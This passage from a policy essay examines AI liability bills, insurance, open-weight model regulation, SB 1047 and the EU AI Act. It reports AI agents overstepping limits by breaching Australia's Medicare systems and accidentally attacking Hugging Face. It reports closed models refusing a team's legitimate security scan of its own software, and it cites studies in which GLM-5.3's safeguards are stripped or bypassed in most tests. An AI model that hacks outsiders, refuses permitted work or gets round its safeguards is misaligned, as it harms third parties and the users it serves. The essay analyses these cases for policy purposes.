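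The cap makes insurance possible by leaving the largest losses with the public. If ten frontier developers had to share a $50bn loss equally, each would owe $5bn, and a firm worth $1bn would go bankrupt and leave $4bn of its share for someone else to pay. Politicians have said little about who would pay it. *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) describes a House resolution against AI bailouts, but the resolution concerns a collapse of the AI market, not compensation for accident victims.

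### The liability bills of autumn 2026

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. "The best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September. But *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that current law may not make creators liable. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an agent acts on its own. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law."

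Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was more optimistic about the civil courts. He told senators that state accident law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices could already support some cases, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). There is some precedent in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, which UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* discusses. The court treated a chatbot app as a product and let a claim over a teenager's suicide go ahead. That case concerned a user, however, and an outsider whom an agent has hacked may find it harder to bring a claim under product law.

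| Proposal | When the developer would be liable |
|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | For defective design, failure to warn or a broken warranty, and in some cases strictly |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | If it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | If its agent causes harm, even if it took reasonable care |
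| Ohm's suggestion to Congress | Strictly, if a cyber incident causes serious injury or death |

The Hawley–Murphy bill would also punish people who operate an agent knowing that it will recklessly cause damage, and Senator Murphy said executives could go to prison. Prison has an advantage over damages because the company's bankruptcy does not protect a manager from it. But a manager who fears prison may withhold a useful agent to avoid a small risk of prosecution, which makes the problem of false alarms worse.

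Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, a discussion draft that Targeted News Service carried on 7 October, would help victims more. If a foreign government could sue under the act, Australia would not have needed to prove in the Medicare case that running an agent without the usual safeguards was unreasonable. But the provable damage was small, so compensation alone would have cost OpenAI almost nothing. Ohm's strict liability would not have applied, because the agent hurt nobody. However, LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm also wanted to let victims of an agent's cyberattack sue for their losses. Weil's punitive damages would fit the case better if a court found that the same monitoring failure could have led to something far worse.

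The AI LEAD Act is the only one of these that clearly accounts for insolvency. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a business that deploys an AI system can ask a court to drop it from a case if the developer is available and solvent. If the developer is bankrupt, the victim can pursue the deployer instead. This gives a hospital or bank a reason to ask whether a supplier could pay for an accident, and new suppliers would often struggle to show that they could.

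None of these proposals had become law by early December. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing bills that include company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump might veto them. In September he said the government's existing powers over technology companies were adequate, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

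### The burden on harmless models

Liability has a clear advantage over licensing because a developer whose model does no harm should owe no damages, whereas a licensing authority makes developers wait whether or not their models are dangerous. In practice, the developer of a harmless model can still be sued, and it has to buy insurance before anyone knows the model is harmless.

Suppose an insurer covers ten models and cannot tell which are dangerous. One has a 1 per cent chance of causing $50bn of harm and the other nine are safe. The insurer expects to pay out $500m, so it charges $50m per model, and the developers of the nine safe models pay $450m for protection they did not need. The $50m premium is 0.5 per cent of revenue for an incumbent with sales of $10bn, and five times the revenue of an entrant with sales of $10m. Insurers also add a margin for costs and profit. At 30 per cent,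 a company rich enough to cover its own losses would save $15m a year that its smaller rivals had to pay.

This objection to compulsory insurance is serious, but entrants also gain when insurance is optional. The $1bn firm can pay for at most 2 per cent of a $50bn accident, while a company with $500bn could pay for all of it. In effect, ordinary liability therefore subsidises a risky entrant at the expense of its potential victims. Big companies can exploit the same gap by putting dangerous work into small subsidiaries. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990) that attempts to escape liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20 per cent between 1967 and 1980. Compulsory insurance removes the risky entrant's undeserved advantage, but it also imposes a false-alarm cost on harmless entrants, and only a better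 test can tell the two kinds of entrant apart.

Liability can also hurt small firms by making suppliers unwilling to sell to them. Vitek, a small company, made jaw implants with a material from DuPont. When the implants failed and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont, which had far more money. DuPont mostly won, but it and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) that patents for implants then fell sharply compared with those for other medical devices. A frontier developer that expected to pay for its customers' accidents could likewise refuse to supply small firms that make risky but useful products, such as tools for testing water-plant software. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from such lawsuits, which brought the materials back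 but made it harder for future victims to get compensation.

### When one accident changes the rules for everyone

A developer that causes a disaster may also cost its competitors money, if frightened lawmakers tighten the rules for the whole industry. If 20 other developers each lose $500m under the new rules, the careless firm has cost its rivals $10bn, which no court will make it repay. An incumbent might survive the rules its own accident provoked, while blameless entrants go out of business.

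Nuclear power is the usual example. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, and most studies have found no clear effect on public health. The owner's customers, insurers, other power companies and taxpayers shared the clean-up cost of about $1bn. Regulators stopped issuing full operating licences for more than a year and ordered expensive changes at other plants. The undamaged reactor next door stayed shut until 1985.

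The Shoreham plant on Long Island, owned by a different company, fared worse. After the accident, regulators required emergency plans for the area around each plant. The local county decided that Long Island could not be evacuated safely and refused to take part in the planning. The company finished the plant at a cost of about $6bn, never sold power from it commercially, and recovered much of the money from its customers.

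However, nuclear power was in trouble long before the accident. Shoreham's expected cost had already risen from under $100m to more than $1bn. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (2016) that costs rose by about 23 per cent a year for American reactors started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident. For those still under construction in 1979, costs rose by 5 to 10 per cent a year, though from a much higher level. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, as demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected and interest rates rose.

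The figures exclude interest during construction, so they understate the harm from delays after the accident. Even so, they show that the industry was already declining when the accident happened. Regulators had been tightening their rules throughout the 1970s, and the accident probably made the decline worse. Nobody has a reliable way to separate the two effects.

New rules after an accident can be justified. If a disaster shows that models are ten times as dangerous as regulators had believed, the expected-cost rule calls for more restriction. Only restrictions that go beyond what the new evidence supports are a false alarm. Australia's response to the Medicare breach is an early, mild example of rules that spread beyond the firm at fault. OpenAI's agent broke in, but other developers will have to report to the new regulator and may face what Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown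 after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) calls "significant penalties". Since the breach revealed a gap in monitoring and reporting, a modest duty to report seems reasonable, even for developers without such an incident.

After Three Mile Island, the power companies realized that each could suffer for another's mistakes. Before the end of 1979 they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Insurers later considered the institute's ratings when setting premiums. AI developers have the same reason to watch one another, but they compete far more directly than regional power companies did, and a new developer lacks the leverage to demand an inspection of an established competitor's laboratory.

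## Open-weight developers and releases that cannot be undone

After Three Mile Island, American regulators could order changes at every reactor in the country. Regulators could not do the same for a dangerous open-weight model, because people would already have copied it to private computers around the world. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that developers who publish a model's weights can stop offering the file and ask download sites to remove it, but anyone with a copy can keep and share it. Developers also cannot see how people use these copies unless a hosting service agrees to watch for misuse.

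Open-weight models also have weaker safeguards. The developer of a closed model can screen requests with classifiers and ban suspicious customers. An open-weight developer has to rely mostly on training the model to refuse, and anyone with the weights can often easily reverse that training, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The most worrying example is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released in August 2026. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee says that a few thousand dollars of computing can strip its safeguards.

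Many attackers would not need to spend even that. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the safeguards on two other Chinese models likewise hardly slowed AISI's testers down.

An authority that wrongly allows an open-weight model cannot correct the mistake. Suppose a dangerous model does $1bn of harm in its first month, and the harm then falls by 5 per cent a month as defences improve. If the developer withdraws a closed model after two months, the total harm is about $2bn, but if the weights are public, it eventually reaches about $20bn. If blocking a harmless model costs $200m, the authority should block the closed model when it is more than about 9 per cent likely to be dangerous, and the open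 one when it is more than about 1 per cent likely.

But if attackers could have used an equally dangerous open model released six months later, this release adds only the first six months of harm, or about $5.3bn, even though it cannot be undone. The threshold then rises to about 3.6 per cent.

### Duties that only a closed developer can meet

False alarms also take a special form for open-weight developers, because some common safety duties assume that the developer still controls the model.

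| Duty | Closed developer | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Can do it | Can do it, but should also test the model with its safeguards removed |
| Publish a safety report | Can do it | Can do it |
| Monitor for misuse | Sees requests on its own computers | Cannot see private use |
| Repair a safeguard | Changes it for every user at once | Can publish a new version, but users may keep the old one |
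| Shut the model down | Can do it within minutes | Can switch off only its own copies |
| Answer for modified versions | Can refuse to allow modification | Cannot prevent it |

A law that imposed the last four duties in full would effectively ban publishing weights, even if it never mentioned weights. The ban would cover harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

Liability for modified versions is less absolute, but it can have the same effect on a developer that earns nothing from its model. Suppose a university laboratory wants to give away a model worth $30m to its users, and there is a 0.1 per cent chance that somebody will modify it and cause $1bn of harm, for which the laboratory would be liable. The expected harm is only $1m, so society should want the release. But the laboratory would bear that expected cost and earn nothing. A company that earned $10m by selling access to the same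 model would accept the liability. Because the laboratory gives the model away, it cannot cover the cost by raising a price. It can avoid the cost only by withholding the weights, in which case users lose the $30m. If the chance of harm were 10 per cent, the expected harm would be $100m, more than the model is worth to its users, and the laboratory's lack of income would be no reason to excuse it from liability.

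Some open-weight developers sell hosting or support, and the House Homeland Security Committee says that leading Chinese developers run heavy losses with help from state funds. New licences for some of their models require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

Academics would be among the main losers from a ban. Kapoor and colleagues point out that researchers need the weights to study how a model works inside, and that they cannot repeat an experiment after a company retires the model they used. Some also need a model without filters, for example to simulate how people behave online, including how they insult each other. Start-ups would lose a cheap base for their products. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $6.12 per task for the open GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. Hospitals and banks would lose models that they can run without sending confidential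 records to anyone, and that no supplier can change or withdraw.

The effect on users in poorer countries is harder to judge. They can adapt open models to languages that large companies neglect. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within a year. But the largest open models need hardware that few people in those countries can afford.

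All these groups could keep the models they already have, because a ban cannot recall those either. A hospital that summarises its records with a 2026 model could still do so in 2028. Its loss would start small and grow as the old model fell further behind newer ones.

### Harm beyond what already exists

Kapoor and colleagues argue for measuring an open model's danger by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models and existing tools such as web search. They propose six steps for estimating it. In the water-plant case, an assessor would identify who might attack and how, how often such attacks already happen, and how well existing defences work. The assessor would then look for evidence that the model makes attacks easier, consider how defenders could respond, and state the assumptions behind the estimate.

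They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. A study might show that a model could describe a dangerous pathogen, for example, without checking whether the same facts were already online. They rated the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws as low at the time. But they found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images, because people could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, so the test does not always favour release.

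In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model built working attacks on six successive versions of the browser for about $1,000 of computing each. Attackers previously needed expertise, a lot of time or access to a restricted model, so the release of GLM-5.3 appears to have added risk. However, similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed, and the whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000. The work also helped defenders, because the researchers reported a previously unpublished flaw, which Firefox's developers then fixed. The paper makes no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

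The marginal-risk test prevents an authority from blaming one release for harm that would have happened without it. For the same reason, M in the expected-cost rule should be the marginal harm. The test is weak because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose attacks on infrastructure cost $1bn a year, each new open model raises that cost by 10 per cent, and the authority allows any release that adds less than 15 per cent. Every model passes, and after 20 releases the attacks cost about $6.7bn a year.

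Open models advanced in small steps in 2026. GLM-5.2 led on cyber skills in June, according to AISI. CAISI, the US government's testing body, then found that Kimi K3 outperformed it. GLM-5.3 followed in August, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which might be even better, was due in early November. A developer could have described each release as a modest improvement on a model that was already available.

An authority could instead compare every model with a fixed baseline. If it allowed a total increase of 50 per cent, the fifth model in the example would fail. But blocking that model would prevent only about a quarter of the total increase, and its developer would be penalised for what four others had done. A fixed baseline would also protect the firms that published early if the fifth developer were a new entrant. It would be better to use the running total to decide how much to spend on defence, and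 to judge each release by the harm that blocking it would prevent.

When the baseline is a closed model, an open model that matches it may add no new ability, but it lacks the closed model's monitoring and classifiers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends this comparison but warns that making it on release day does not establish how much harm will follow, because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections.

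### How far open models trail closed ones

If the best closed models are ahead of open ones, trusted defenders can use them to find and repair flaws before attackers get an equally good open model. Estimates of how much time defenders have depend on which tests researchers use. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a much longer lag on tests with secret questions than on public ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models to public tests or accidentally train on the answers.

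| Ability and source | Models or date | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General, Epoch AI | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Public benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* | 9 benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* | 8 benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Cyber, AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
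| Cyber, AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cyber, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

AISI's estimate combines two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test compares open and closed models but doesn't measure how either would do against a well-protected target.

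The House committees write that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. They rely on Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model announced five months earlier. Barry combines many tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and finds a slightly longer lag for the same model. The two results are compatible, since a model can catch up on one important skill before it catches up on average. The skill that attackers need most may matter more to defenders than the average.

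Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during those five months, according to Fasano and colleagues. But users are protected only once someone repairs a flaw and they install the repair. Suppose defenders close 8 per cent of the remaining flaws each month. Then 66 per cent are still open after five months and 43 per cent after ten, so halving the lag from ten months to five leaves attackers with about 50 per cent more flaws. The Firefox experiment suggests that speeding up updates is an effective way to use the time, because attackers can use a published repair to locate the flaw.

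There is little public evidence yet of what attackers have done with the newest models. The researcher Nathan Lambert observed that, by 6 October, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). But the model had been available for little more than a month, and investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used. The House Homeland Security Committee cites press reports that someone breached several South Korean banks that autumn with a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, so criminals do seem to be using some open models.

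### California's SB 1047

The best-known attempt to regulate models that might be released openly was SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in the California legislature in February 2024. In its final form it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100m to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The early text defined this to include all copies and modified versions, and critics took that to cover copies other people had downloaded. On that reading, no developer could have legally published a covered model's weights.

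Legislators later limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled. Anyone who spent more than $10m on fine-tuning a covered model, and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, would have become responsible for the modified version. Below either threshold, the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care, before release, that neither its model nor modified versions posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500m of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. Other amendments in August 2024 dropped a planned agency, removed criminal penalties for perjury and limited the state's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred.

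After these changes, the bill no longer banned open weights. A developer could have published a covered model's weights if careful tests, including tests of modified versions, showed no unreasonable risk. The developer would still have been unsure how a court would judge its care if someone else misused the model, and that uncertainty would have been greater for an open model than for a closed one.

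Meta, then the leading American open-weight developer, made this its main objection to the bill. OpenAI also opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic concluded after the amendments that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk supported it, although his company xAI had published the weights of its Grok-1 model that March. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* that the bill would harm universities and small developers. None of them could afford a $100m training run, so the law would not have applied to them directly. But much of the harm from a false alarm would still have fallen on them, because if Meta had stopped publishing its largest models, they would have lost access, while Meta could have kept using the models itself.

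Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His message dealt mainly with how the bill chose which models to cover, and criticised it for both missed dangers and false alarms. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as large ones, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a risky setting.

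Later data support his worry about smaller models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a leading Chinese open model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, about a seventeenth of SB 1047's threshold. It scores 148 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, about the same as Grok 4, a closed model that may have taken more than 80 times as much computing. The bill would not have covered Kimi K2.5 even if Californians had built it. That weakens both the claim that the bill would have ended open-weight AI and the claim that it would have made open-weight AI safe.

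### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open models from some duties. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights, design and instructions under a free licence does not have to prepare technical documents for the authorities or for businesses that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the exemption does not cover models whose licences forbid commercial use or require very large users to ask for permission. A Chinese developer that adopted the new terms described by the House committees would therefore lose the exemption.

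The exemption also ends if the model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP. An open-weight developer above that threshold has the same duties as a closed one. It can test its model and reduce the risks before release, but afterwards it can report only the incidents it hears about. The Commission may order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but if the weights are already published, such an order would stop only the official downloads. According to the Act's recitals, compliance is harder to secure after an open release, so early notice to the AI Office is especially important.

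This design has an advantage over the first draft of SB 1047 because most of the effort comes while the developer still has control of the model. Its weakness is the 10^25 threshold. Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and every other open-weight model from late 2025 or early 2026 with an estimate in the same Epoch AI data fall below it. The Commission can designate such a model individually, but by the time officials have shown that it is among the most capable, people may have downloaded it many thousands of times.

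American federal policy leaves a wider gap. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews cover some closed frontier models but apparently no open ones. The reviews therefore miss the models that nobody can withdraw, while a company could withdraw the reviewed ones within minutes.

### When users turn to foreign models

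A national law deters open releases only from developers who fear its penalties. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI and American security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that publish the weights of capable models. If American or European rules kept domestic developers from doing the same, many users could switch to a Chinese model. A false alarm would hurt domestic developers and their users, and an attacker could still download a foreign model.

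The House report of November 2026 shows how easily companies switch. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, all use Chinese open-weight models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that an Airbnb assistant based on Alibaba's Qwen handles about 80,000 customer conversations a day, and that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Airbnb had publicly said it chose Qwen because it is "fast and cheap".

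The report is good evidence that users would switch to Chinese models if a rule removed American open models, but it does not show that any rule has caused this so far. The United States had no law against open releases, and these companies switched because of price and performance.

False alarms by closed models have led at least one company to use an open model instead. When an OpenAI system accidentally attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models, closed models failed to help with the defence, so the company used the open-weight GLM-5.2. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused another team's request for a security scan of its own software. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI argues in The Next Web's report that open models' successes in defence are overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week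 while a hospital needs longer.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Republican chairmen of the two House committees want the government to support American open-weight models and keep Chinese ones out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) describes legislation with a similar aim. Excluding Chinese models without a good domestic substitute would hurt lawful users but would not affect attackers, because criminals do not follow procurement rules.

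Some American substitutes exist. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, and Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 31B, from April 2026. On Epoch's index of general ability, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141, against 152 for the Chinese open model Kimi K2.6 and 158 for OpenAI's own closed GPT-5.5. If hacking skills follow the same pattern, blocking gpt-oss-120b now would protect almost nobody and would give American firms one less reason to give up Chinese models.

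Displacement can change the decision even when a model is dangerous. In the example at the start of this section, blocking a dangerous model prevented $5.3bn of harm, so a block was justified if the probability that the model was dangerous was at least about 3.6 per cent. If nine in ten attackers could do the same damage with a foreign model, the block would prevent only $530m of harm, and the probability would have to be above 27 per cent.

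Closed developers gain from a ban on open weights whether or not it improves safety, because it removes their cheapest competitors. Lawfare repeats an Axios report in which someone close to the Trump administration said that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for such a ban every three to five months. The claim is anonymous and secondhand, but Salop and Scheffman's theory would predict such lobbying.

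### What a restriction can still buy

The displacement argument fails when the domestic model is ahead of every foreign one. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April 2026, attackers would have had its abilities about five months before GLM-5.3 provided them. Keeping the weights private gave defenders those months, though it did not prevent the danger. Restricting an open model that only equals the best foreign one gives defenders no extra time. Regulators should therefore compare each model with the best alternative that is already free to download, and concentrate on the few models that are clearly ahead of it.

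For those few, a delay may be enough. A developer can offer the model through its own servers for some months, watch for misuse, and publish the weights once defenders have caught up. Suppose the delay costs users $20m a month because they cannot yet run the model privately. With the harm figures used above, a three-month delay would avoid about $2.9bn of damage if the model was dangerous and defenders used the time well. The delay would be worthwhile if the model were more than about 2 per cent likely to be dangerous. A permanent ban would prevent more harm only until another developer caught up.

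Foreign developers might also slow down. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Judging by Anthropic's later tests, the two weeks achieved little. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. If it did, a Western restriction would gain more time, but Airbnb and other companies that rely on free Chinese models would have to pay more for a closed model or settle for an older open one.
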